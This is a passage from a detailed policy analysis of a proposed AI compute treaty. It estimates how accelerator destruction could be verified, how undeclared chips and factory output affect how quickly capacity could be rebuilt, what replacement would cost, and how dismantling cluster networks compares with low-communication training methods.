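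An owner could instead disable its chips electronically, for example by permanently changing settings inside the processor. The MIRI draft would allow this, since it accepts either destruction or "rendering permanently inoperable". Disabling would be much faster than shredding and would not require dismantling the servers. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, although they leave these out of their draft. They see no sign that today's chips have secure mechanisms of this sort.

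An inspector would struggle to confirm that electronic disabling was permanent. A chip that does not respond to a test may only have a loose connection or altered software. Even a change that the manufacturer regards as permanent may not last. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher restored memory and computing power that Nvidia had switched off at the factory in a card that uses the same processor as its A100 accelerator. She did not get the high-speed links between chips fully working, and the result may not carry over to newer models, but it gives negotiators reason to be wary of claims that disabling is permanent. Electronic disabling also leaves the memory intact.

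| What the owner does | What survives | What an inspector can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the power | Everything | The machines are off at the moment |
| Takes the accelerators out of the servers | Working accelerators | The servers are empty |
| Breaks the circuit board | Often the processor and memory | The board is broken |
| Disables the chip electronically | The memory, and perhaps a processor that someone can revive | The chip fails a test |
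| Crushes the package | Perhaps some whole memory stacks | Visible damage, with X-rays needed for the inside |
| Shreds the package into pieces smaller than a memory stack | Scrap | Sampled fragments contain nothing reusable |

Disabling chips could still be useful before shredding. If the owner disabled every chip in the first week, a thief or a government that changed its mind would find it harder to use the chips waiting to be shredded. Disabled chips should still count in full until they are shredded, for the same reason that START I set deadlines for finishing the destruction of a bomber.

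### The chips nobody declared

Perfect shredding does nothing about a chip that never reached the shredder. Let *u* be the share of a country's accelerators that it did not declare, and *d* the share of its declared accelerators that it destroyed. The share that remains is

*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents, fails to declare 5% of them, and destroys 90% of the rest. It has 95,000 of the 950,000 it declared left, plus the 50,000 it didn't declare. That makes 145,000, or 14.5% of its original stock. The inspectors know of only 95,000, so the true figure is about one and a half times what they believe. Even if the country destroyed enough declared chips to cut its total stock by 90%, half of the remaining 100,000 would be undeclared.

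| Share never declared | Left after destroying 50% of the declared stock | Left after destroying 90% | Left after destroying 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 10.9% | 1% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 55% | 19% | 10% |

Undeclared chips matter more as the cuts get deeper. If both sides destroy half of their declared accelerators, a hidden 5% is a small part of what each has left, but if they destroy everything they declared, a side with a hidden 5% has the only accelerators. In the example, its 50,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 116 days if the owner could connect them in one cluster. A negotiator who wants very deep cuts should therefore spend more on finding undeclared chips than on verifying the destruction of declared ones.

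The real share is unknown but unlikely to be zero. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for one to ten model sites. The owners of these chips have a reason not to report them. Their government may not know where all the chips are, so an incomplete declaration would not prove bad faith.

Inspectors could find the missing chips more easily if their owners kept them in large groups. In its notes on the earlier draft, If Anyone Builds It says that a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. It says the answer is unclear for 1,000 chips, and that the search would probably become quite difficult below 100. Inspectors might therefore miss a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which could pass the draft's training limit in twelve days. A cluster of 100 would take about four months.

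Hidden chips still leave signs. A manufacturer may have sold more chips than the register lists, or a building may use more electricity than its declared purpose explains. Staff may talk, and owners need spare parts and repairs, so Scher and colleagues want the authorities to watch the repair trade as well as the smugglers. Chips can also be detected online. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* reports that a security firm identified 32 restricted Nvidia B300s on a Chinese telecoms network through a monitoring tool that had no password. Nvidia disputed the significance of the finding, and a careful owner would set a password.

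A false identity would show up in the records. The same serial number might appear twice, or the electronic identity might disagree with the label or with the manufacturer's files. If a chip with a destruction certificate later turned up in a repair shop, either the certificate or the chip's identity would be false. Customs officers and repairers could look for such cases if the inspectors gave them the serial numbers of the destroyed chips.

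An owner might also hand over genuine but old chips and keep its best ones. A clause that only set a number of accelerators to destroy would make this easy, because a V100 would count as much as an H100. Counting H100-equivalents would only reduce the problem. A V100 does about an eighth as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, and at Hackaday's price of about £200 each, including the adapter, eight would cost about £1,600, a small fraction of the price of one H100. Large purchases would push up the price of old chips, and inspectors might notice them. It would be safer to list by serial number the chips that each owner must destroy, and to give no credit for chips it acquired after the register closed.

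### The model site

If the model site used H100s, its owner would have to destroy 100,000 packages from 12,500 servers. A site of the same capacity that used Google's TPUv7 would have about 43,500 packages, and destroying them would take less than half as long.

No one seems to have measured how fast accelerators can be destroyed under inspection, so this estimate assumes five inspection stations, each working 400 minutes a day. A team at each station takes two minutes to match a package to the register, record it and feed it into the shredder. Each station therefore handles 200 packages a day, and the site handles 1,000. To keep up, technicians have to take apart 125 servers a day, after testing the chips while they are still running. At that rate, the whole job takes 100 working days, or 20 weeks.

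The estimate depends mostly on the assumption of two minutes per package. At five minutes, the job would take 50 weeks. Adding a second daily shift would cut the two-minute estimate to 10 weeks. The shredder is unlikely to cause delays, since 1,000 packages a day is only two or three a minute.

The owner would lose chips that cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, or $31 million for every day of shredding. The rest of the servers, the network and the building would survive, but the servers would be of little use without compatible accelerators. Proving the destruction would cost $4 million, about 0.1% of the value of the chips, if fifty people worked eight hours a day at $100 an hour for the 100 days. Scher and colleagues expect that the US government could take private accelerators under its power of eminent domain, but it would have to compensate the owners, who would therefore receive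 most of the money spent.

A country with ten model sites and one shredding line would need almost four years. The MIRI draft requires a state that wants to leave to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, either hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this duty goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. To destroy the accelerators at ten model sites within the year, a state would need four lines running from the start. A state that was leaving because it wanted its accelerators back would have a strong reason to work slowly, so the other parties would be safer if the shredding were finished before anyone gave notice.

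## Replacing destroyed accelerators: factory output, time and cost

In late 2026, the factories that make AI accelerators could replace the world's entire stock of them in about a year. Replacing the model site's 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about one day of their output. Replacing destroyed accelerators would take several years only if an agreement also closed or dismantled the factories, and it would always take much longer for a state that could not buy from the best factories.

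### The tightest links in the production chain

Production starts with wafers, thin discs of silicon on which a factory makes many processors at once. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI processors, mostly in Taiwan, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processors by advanced packaging. Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, which was packaging until early 2025 and has been memory since.

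The supply of processor wafers has had the most slack. Epoch AI estimates that the world's factories supplied 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for the chips of 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used only about 12% of them. Makers of phones, PCs and network equipment used most of the rest, so an AI company that wanted more wafers could outbid them. Outbidding them will get harder because Nvidia's new Rubin chips need a more advanced process, and AI takes a larger share of that process's capacity.

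Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded quickly. It could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times as many. (Packaging capacity also comes in wafers, because the processor and its memory sit on a thin layer of silicon wiring.)

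High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been the tightest limit on accelerator production since 2025. All three large suppliers have sold nearly everything they can make, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, plans to put less memory in next year's flagship chip than it originally intended.

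| Input | Main makers | Output | Lead time before a finished chip ships | Supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | 3.2–3.5 million for the chips of 2025 | About 16 weeks | Tightening |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | About 8 weeks | Easier than in 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About $35 billion of sales in 2025 | About 5 months from the start of the memory wafer | Sold out |
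| EUV lithography machines | ASML | A few dozen a year | Years, because each machine needs a factory around it | Limits new factories |

The last row covers the machines that print the finest patterns on a wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and one machine can weigh 165 tonnes. A shortage of EUV machines limits how many new factories can open, but it does not stop a working factory from making chips.

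Chip factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. TSMC already knew how to make the chips and could buy every machine it needed, so a less experienced builder would probably take longer.

Because of these lead times, a large number of unfinished chips are always in production. If the world makes 35 million H100-equivalents a year, an estimate that the figures below support, 16 weeks of production is about 11 million, enough for 110 model sites. A clause that covered only finished accelerators in data centres would miss all of these unfinished chips. Nvidia and AMD also hold stocks of finished chips and parts, which a government could seize on the day it left the agreement.

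### A formula for the reversal time

Suppose a party destroys computing capacity *K*. The output available to it starts at *p* a year and grows at a continuous rate *g*, so that after *s* years it has reached *p*e^(*gs*) a year. Adding up this output from the first day to time *t* gives the total capacity it has acquired:

(*p*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1).

The party has replaced what it lost when this total equals *K*. Solving for *t* gives the reversal time:

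*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gK*/*p*).

If output doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69. A party that destroyed one year's output, so that *K* equals *p*, would need ln(1.69)/0.69 = 0.76 years, or about nine months, to replace it. If output stayed flat, it would need a full year, because *t* approaches *K*/*p* as *g* approaches zero.

Growth in output matters more when a party destroys more chips. If output doubled every year, a party could replace ten years' worth of current output in three years, because the factories would be making eight times as much by the end. Each additional chip destroyed therefore adds less delay than the one before. Limiting the factories, and so *p* and *g*, avoids this problem.

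The delay could be longer than the formula gives, because new chips need servers, power and a building, and other buyers may have ordered them already. It could also be shorter, because a party can start stockpiling chips before it tells anyone that it plans to leave.

### The world's stock and yearly output

Nobody publishes a count of the world's accelerators, so *K* and *p* must be estimated. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures give a higher total of about 20 million for 2022 to 2025, if the last quarter kept to the trend, including 9.7 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a later cut in the estimate for one Amazon chip, from 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, which lowers the total by less than a million H100-equivalents.

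Output in 2026 has been much higher. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips this year, equal to 23 million H100s. If Nvidia's share of production matches its share of the capacity already in use, about two-thirds, the world total is about 35 million H100-equivalents. Sales in 2025 were about 14 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Growth at that rate would also give about 35 million in 2026.

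The agreement between the two methods is reassuring but not conclusive, because both rely on the same institute's data. The Nvidia estimate also accounts for low-precision arithmetic slightly differently from the sales figures, so their H100-equivalent units are not exactly the same.

Customers will have received about 55 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, 20 million of them through 2025 and 35 million this year. Some older chips no longer work and some newer ones are not yet installed, but growth has been so fast that neither changes the total much.

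With *K* at 55 million, *p* at 35 million a year and output doubling every nine months, the formula gives 11.6 months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that most of its estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low, so the table varies *K* and *p* by that factor.

| Stock destroyed (H100-equivalents) | Output of 23 million a year | Output of 35 million a year | Output of 52 million a year |
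|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 55 million | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 83 million | 19 months | 15 months | 12 months |

The column for 52 million may be the most accurate for a party that left the agreement at the end of 2026, because output by then will be well above the year's average. Even with the worst combination of errors, replacement would take only 19 months.

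The growth rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which would mean doubling about every 11 months instead of every nine. This slower growth would add only a month to the central case. If the memory shortage stopped growth, replacement would take 19 months.

An agreement that destroyed the world's accelerators but left the factories alone would therefore set computing capacity back by one to two years. Capacity could recover even if every party stayed in the agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the parties would track new chips and keep them in monitored buildings, but after a year those buildings could hold as many chips as their owners had destroyed. A state could then seize the chips, and its reversal time would depend on how quickly it could take over the buildings. Destroying existing accelerators would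 cause a lasting delay only if the parties also limited the production of new ones.

### Running, idle and dismantled factories

The parties could limit production by stopping the factories but leaving them intact, or by removing and destroying the factories' machines. Either way, a party that wants its capacity back must wait for production to restart, and the formula applies only from that point.

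If factories keep running, replacing the world stock would take about 12 months. A buyer who could divert finished chips from other customers might refill the model site within weeks. Otherwise, the buyer would wait about five months, which is how long it takes to turn a new memory wafer into a finished accelerator. The wait would be longer if the buyer could not get a place in the queue for memory.

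**Factories are idle but intact.** Nobody seems to have tested how long a leading-edge factory would take to restart after years without work. Staff would have left, machines would need checking, and suppliers of chemicals and spare parts would have found other customers. If restarting took six months and making the first chips took another five, the wait would be 11 months. If production then resumed at half its 2026 level and doubled every year, the factories would replace the destroyed world stock after 31 months in total.

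**If the factories and their tools are gone,** building a new factory would take roughly 54 months, judging by the Arizona factory. The first chips would take another five months, for a total of almost five years. If the new factories started at 5 million H100-equivalents a year and doubled their output every year, the world stock would take eight years to recover.

| State of the factories | Wait for the first new chips | Time to refill the model site | Time to replace the world stock |
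|---|---|---|---|
| Running | None | Weeks to 5 months | 12 months |
| Idle but intact | 11 months | 11 months | 31 months |
| Dismantled | 59 months | 5 years | 8 years |

The restart time and the starting output are assumptions, so the lower two rows show only the scale of the delay. They still show that idling the factories delays a small rebuild proportionally far more than a large one. Rebuilding the model site takes nearly a year instead of weeks or months because it has to wait for the first chips, though it needs only two days' production once they arrive.

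Scher and colleagues want their agreement to postpone superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Losing the whole world stock of chips, along with the factories, might be enough to cause a ten-year delay after the agreement broke down. Replacing that stock would take just over ten years if the new factories started with 1 million H100-equivalents a year instead of 5 million. A delay that long is much less likely for the model site, since even those smaller factories would refill it within about six weeks of opening.

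China's experience with lithography is the best evidence for a long delay. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and Epoch AI thinks China's own machines will probably not be ready until after 2030. A rich state with a large electronics industry and strong reasons to hurry would then have gone without them for at least eleven years. If an agreement dismantled the factories of ASML, its suppliers and TSMC, rebuilding them could take a similar time.

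The comparison has two weaknesses. First, China has had to develop a technology it never had, whereas countries that dismantled their factories would still have the engineers, drawings and patents. They would probably be faster, at least in the first few years, before people retired or forgot. Second, China has made AI chips without EUV. SMIC, its leading manufacturer, uses an older kind of lithography machine to make the processors in Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100. That is slow by current standards, but an owner with enough of them could train a dangerous model. An agreement that dismantled only factories with EUV machines would not affect SMIC's.

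A clause that went further would have to cover older factories, which also make chips for phones, cars and PCs. Governments would be far more willing to give up production that serves only AI. Advanced packaging and HBM come closest to serving only AI, because AI accelerators use almost all of both. But companies have expanded both quickly. TSMC added about 55,000 wafers a month of packaging capacity in two years. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had about 5,000 wafers a month in HBM production at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to have 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. CXMT could move wafers to HBM because it already made ordinary memory on similar lines. If the parties dismantled only the steps specific to AI and kept the ordinary memory factories, they should probably plan for a delay of about two or three years.

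Inspectors could monitor chip factories more easily than warehouses of accelerators, because factories are few and very large, and an EUV machine is too big to remove in a van. That would keep *D*, the detection delay, short for most of the rebuilding period, so the other parties could respond long before the first new chip appeared. Dismantling factories would therefore make reversal slow and give early warning of it, while destroying accelerators but leaving the factories running would do neither.

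### States with and without access to the leading factories

The results so far treat the world as a single buyer. But a state that leaves an agreement can use only the chips it can make or buy, and states have very unequal access to the leading factories.

Huawei will probably produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Epoch AI converts these into 880,000 and 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei also depends on foreign parts, including the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies stockpiled before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of that stockpile this year.

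| Huawei's chips in 2026 | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. They provide about 120,000 H100-equivalents, so a year's production of them would barely fill the model site. The world's factories could fill it in a day, and Huawei could fill it in about six weeks if it used its whole 2026 output. However, the 950PR would be a poor choice for some of the work. Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's input, because slow memory affects that stage least.

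Processors are less of a problem for China than memory. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend processors. An agreement meant to slow a Chinese rebuild should therefore focus on memory. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could still produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around eight times as much as in 2026, but Nvidia's output would be about a hundred times larger.

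The formula converts this gap into months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares hold, by the end of 2026 the United States will have about 40 million H100-equivalents and China about 5.5 million. Suppose both countries destroyed all their AI chips and then left the agreement.

| Party and its supply | Capacity to replace | Starting output available | Reversal time |
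|---|---|---|---|
| United States, with 72% of world output | 40 million | 25 million a year | 12 months |
| United States, with a tenth of world output | 40 million | 3.5 million a year | 32 months |
| China, if Huawei kept its full 2026 output and doubled it yearly | 5.5 million | 0.88 million a year | 29 months |
| China, with Chinese HBM only | 5.5 million | 0.12 million a year | 44 months |

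The last row assumes that the growth Epoch AI expects up to 2028 continues after that. It leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and including them might shorten the time by a few months. Even so, China would need more than three times as long as the United States to replace one-seventh as much. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to reject a deal in which both sides destroyed their accelerators but TSMC and the memory makers carried on as before.

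The American advantage depends on other countries. TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and ASML is Dutch. If the United States left the agreement and those countries stayed in and refused to supply it, it might get only a small part of world output. With a tenth of that output, it would need 32 months, which is close to China's time. TSMC's factories in Arizona and Micron's memory production would make up some of the loss, and the US government could put great pressure on its allies. But the second row shows that a promise by suppliers not to sell to a party that leaves could add more delay than destroying twice as many chips.

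China could also get chips from abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power at that time. Legal exports could replace destroyed chips faster. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In the formula, one delivery of that size would replace over half of what China had destroyed.

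Smuggled memory would help Huawei as well. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be enough to replace China's present stock in six months. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible, and customs officers would surely notice some of it. Still, inspectors would learn more about how fast China could rebuild from the trade in memory than from the number of Ascend chips on sale.

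By 2030 the gap in reversal time may be smaller. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. A clause that relied on China's shortage of HBM would then have lost most of its effect, so the parties would need to review the estimates every year or two.

### Better algorithms shrink the task

A party that has lost its accelerators may not need to replace all of them, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues accept that, for this reason, models trained at their proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations will become more capable over time.

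Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that trend continued during the rebuilding, a party could use far fewer than the model site's 100,000 H100-equivalents to match what that site can train today.

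| Time since destruction | Needed if the requirement halves every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (factories running) | 55,000 | 35,000 | 19,000 |
| 31 months (factories idle) | 22,000 | 6,800 | 1,400 |
| 60 months (factories dismantled) | 5,100 | 550 | 24 |

The bottom row is the least reliable, because nobody knows whether a trend measured on small, early language models would hold for another five years. Researchers would also have lost most of the accelerators they need to test their ideas. Progress would probably slow, but it would not stop, because ideas published before the destruction would still be useful.

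Even modest algorithmic progress changes the calculations above. With factories running, the world needs about 12 months to replace its stock of chips, but only six to nine months to recover the same ability to train models, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed while factory output rises. Dismantling factories is useful mainly because it causes long delays, but these also give algorithms the most time to improve. After five years at the central rate of progress, a party could do the model site's work with 550 H100-equivalents, fewer than a hidden cluster might contain.

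Better software can also get more out of the chips that remain. Epoch AI notes that the same hardware can run a model more than ten times faster or slower depending on the software. This affects inference more than training, but a party with few chips could serve many more users by improving its software.

Scher and colleagues therefore combine their limits on hardware with restrictions on AI research. They put the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times their limit. At the central rate, the computing needed to train a model of that quality would halve twice in 16 months, bringing it down to the limit. If research continued freely, a hardware clause would need a lower limit every few years to have the same effect. However, a research ban is much harder to verify than the destruction of chips, because researchers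 can keep new ideas in a notebook.

### What the replacements would cost

The owner of the model site could replace the computing power of its $3.1 billion of H100s for much less, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. The table uses Epoch AI's prices, and the price for the Ascend 950DT is rough.

| Chip | Number needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
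| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | $25,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Nvidia B200 | 39,600 | $37,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Nvidia B300 | 39,600 | $43,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Google TPUv7 | 43,500 | $11,700 | $0.5 billion |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 130,000 | $20,000 | $2.6 billion |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 200,000 | About $20,000 | About $4 billion |

Google's chips look cheap partly because the price is what Google pays its suppliers, and an outside customer would pay more. The two Nvidia chips a buyer would most likely choose today cost about half as much as the destroyed H100s did.

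A government that controlled the whole supply chain could replace the chips for even less. The four largest American designers spent $52 billion on memory, processors, packaging and other parts in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about $3,900 for each of the roughly 13.5 million H100-equivalents they sold, so the parts for the model site would cost around $400 million. The rest of the market price is mostly profit and development costs, which a government rushing to rebuild could refuse to pay or pay later.

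China would pay more for the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, a little smaller than the model site. It cost $6.4 billion including the building, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. A site with the newest American chips would cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, so the Chinese builder pays around two and a half times as much. The Huawei site also needs 170 megawatts of IT power, twice the 85 megawatts needed by the American site, which would have more capacity.

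None of these sums would stop a determined state or even a large company. Anthropic is now spending almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, enough to buy the model site's B300s every 16 days. If the average accelerator sells for about the price of a B300, customers will pay Nvidia roughly $250 billion for accelerators in 2026, and the model site's B300s would make up less than 1% of that.

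A large buyer such as Google can get chips quickly as well as pay for them. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI. They were equivalent to 2 million H100s, enough for 20 model sites, and would have cost about $9 billion at the 2025 price of a TPUv7.

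Replacing the world stock would cost far more, about $940 billion for 55 million H100-equivalents at the price of a B300. No single company could pay that in a year, although the industry is already buying chips at more than half that rate. A lack of money could delay a country rebuilding on this scale as much as limited factory output would. A buyer with $1.7 billion to replace the model site's chips would spend most of its time waiting for memory.

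## Dismantling the interconnect or putting chips into storage

Some owners would refuse to shred working accelerators but might agree to dismantle the network that connects them, or to lock the chips in a warehouse under seal. Either step would interrupt large training runs, but the most valuable hardware would survive, and an owner that kept all the parts could reassemble the cluster in about a month.

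### How slow links hold up training

During training, each group of chips processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The groups then combine their results, update the model and start on the next batch. The chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, and a chip that finishes early has to wait for the others.

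Large models also need chips to share the work on a single calculation, so they exchange results within every layer of the model. Engineers keep this traffic inside a server or rack, where the links are fastest. The table combines Nvidia's specifications with figures from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

| Link | Bandwidth in each direction |
|---|---|
| Between GPUs in an NVL72 rack | 7,200 gigabits per second (Gbps) per GPU |
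| Between H100s in an eight-chip server | 3,600 Gbps per GPU |
| From an NVL72 rack to the rest of the cluster | 400 Gbps per GPU |
| Business internet connection | 10 Gbps in total |

Epoch AI also illustrates the effect of lower bandwidth with a hypothetical training run. In it, 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The sites compute for about five seconds per batch, then exchange results over links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. The exchange takes 0.22 seconds, including about 0.025 seconds of signal travel time. Only the remaining 0.195 seconds depends on bandwidth, so a tenfold cut in bandwidth would raise it to 1.95 seconds.

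| Bandwidth between sites | Computing | Exchanging results | Whole step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 s | 0.22 s | 5.2 s | None |
| One tenth | 5 s | 2.0 s | 7.0 s | 1.3 times |
| One hundredth | 5 s | 19.5 s | 24.5 s | 4.7 times |
| One thousandth | 5 s | 195 s | 200 s | 38 times |

A tenfold cut therefore makes training only a third slower. It might not slow training if the owner could overlap the exchange with the computing, since two seconds of exchange fit inside five seconds of computing.

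The same cut inside a rack would slow training more. If chips spend a share *c* of each step sending data and cannot compute at the same time, a tenfold cut in bandwidth makes the step 1 + 9*c* times as long. If *c* is one fifth, training would take 2.8 times as long.

### Taking the network apart

The procedure would start from the register that Scher and colleagues propose. No treaty has set out the remaining steps, but they could be as follows.

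1. Inspectors record every server, switch and network card while the cluster is still working, so that they know what they should find later.
2. Technicians unplug the cables and optical parts and take out the switches.
3. They remove the servers' network cards and block the empty slots.
4. The owner moves the servers into separate rooms or buildings, with only the connections that their permitted work needs.
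5. Inspectors watch the owner shred the network parts, or seal them in a store.

All these parts come apart at assembly joints, so only shredding would keep the owner from reusing them.

The clause also has to specify how small the remaining groups of connected chips must be. If the model site used H100s, removing the network would leave 12,500 servers with eight chips each. One server would need four years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. If the site used Nvidia's B200s instead, it would have about 550 NVL72 racks, each equal to 180 H100s, and a single rack could reach the limit in about two months. The owner would therefore also have to remove the switches and copper links inside the racks.

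Servers that are disconnected from each other can still run trained models. An owner that mostly sells inference might therefore readily accept dismantling the interconnect, and a state worried about what existing models can do would gain little from it.

### Reconnecting the model site

The network costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $600 million for the model site's 122 megawatts. Bernstein's cost shares give about $550 million. To give every chip its full 400 Gbps throughout the cluster, the site would need about 3,900 switches in three layers. Epoch AI puts the price of a Broadcom switch with 128 such connections at $20,000, so the switches would cost $78 million, a small part of the total. Optical parts, cables, network cards and suppliers' profits would account for most of the rest.

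Such a network has about 300,000 cables. If a technician needed ten minutes to fit and test each one, 250 people working eight hours a day would finish in 25 days. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost $5 million. The estimated time is close to that of the best documented case, xAI's first Colossus, which had 100,000 accelerators. Nvidia announced in October 2024 that it had begun training 19 days after the first rack arrived, though xAI was unusually fast and the building was already prepared.

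If the owner had shredded the network equipment, it would also have to wait for new parts. Switch chips use advanced wafers, which take about 16 weeks to become finished chips. With another month for assembly and delivery and a month for installation, reversal would take about six months. The owner could shorten this to a month or two by buying parts meant for other customers or taking them from its own ordinary data centres.

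| What the owner did | Reversal time | Reversal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the network and stored the parts nearby | About 1 month | $5 million |
| Shredded the network | 1–2 months with diverted parts, about 6 months with new ones | $600 million |
| Stored the accelerators nearby and kept the network | About 1 month | A few million dollars |
| Stored the accelerators and shredded the network | 1–2 months with diverted parts, about 6 months with new ones | $600 million |

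While the chip factories are running, the owner could replace shredded accelerators in weeks to five months, and replacing a shredded network would take about as long. The two steps differ much more if an agreement also closes the factories that make accelerators. The owner could still replace the network, because other factories would go on making switches for the ordinary internet.

Network parts also come from more companies than high-bandwidth memory does. Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell, Cisco and Huawei all design switch chips, although most of these companies depend on TSMC for production. Several American and Chinese companies make optical parts, including Innolight and Eoptolink, two of the largest suppliers. China would therefore find it easier to replace a network than its accelerators. The switches inside NVL72 racks are an exception and would be the best network parts to destroy, because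 only Nvidia makes them and they have no use outside AI.

### Training with very little communication

Results from research into training models over slow links weaken the case for relying on dismantling the interconnect. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, with ordinary methods, training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

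Douillard and colleagues changed this in 2023 with DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. They found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic between them 500-fold. Later versions compress the data or send it while the chips are computing.

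*DiLoCoX* (2025) extends the approach to models with more than 100 billion parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) removes the need for all sites to synchronise at once. In its experiments, chips spent much less time idle, and the results were comparable to DiLoCo's or nearly as good. Training is also disrupted less when a connection fails.

Volunteers and small companies' training runs over the internet are still small. According to Epoch AI, the largest used about one-thousandth as much computing as Grok 4. One run, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion parameters. Its sites worked independently for 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes synchronising. The largest active network at the end of 2025 had about one three-hundredth of the computing power of a frontier data centre.

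Splitting training across separate sites also wastes computing. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of six for 10,000 sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is more optimistic, citing evidence that the method works better as models grow and beats ordinary training in some settings. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns the number of sites and the second the size of the model, but nobody has tested either at the scale of the model site.

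If Epoch AI's extrapolation is applied to the model site's 550 racks, the site's effective computing power would fall by a factor of about 3.4, from that of 100,000 H100s to that of 29,000. The site would take about 200 days instead of 58 to match the computing used for Grok 4, and it would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under ten hours.

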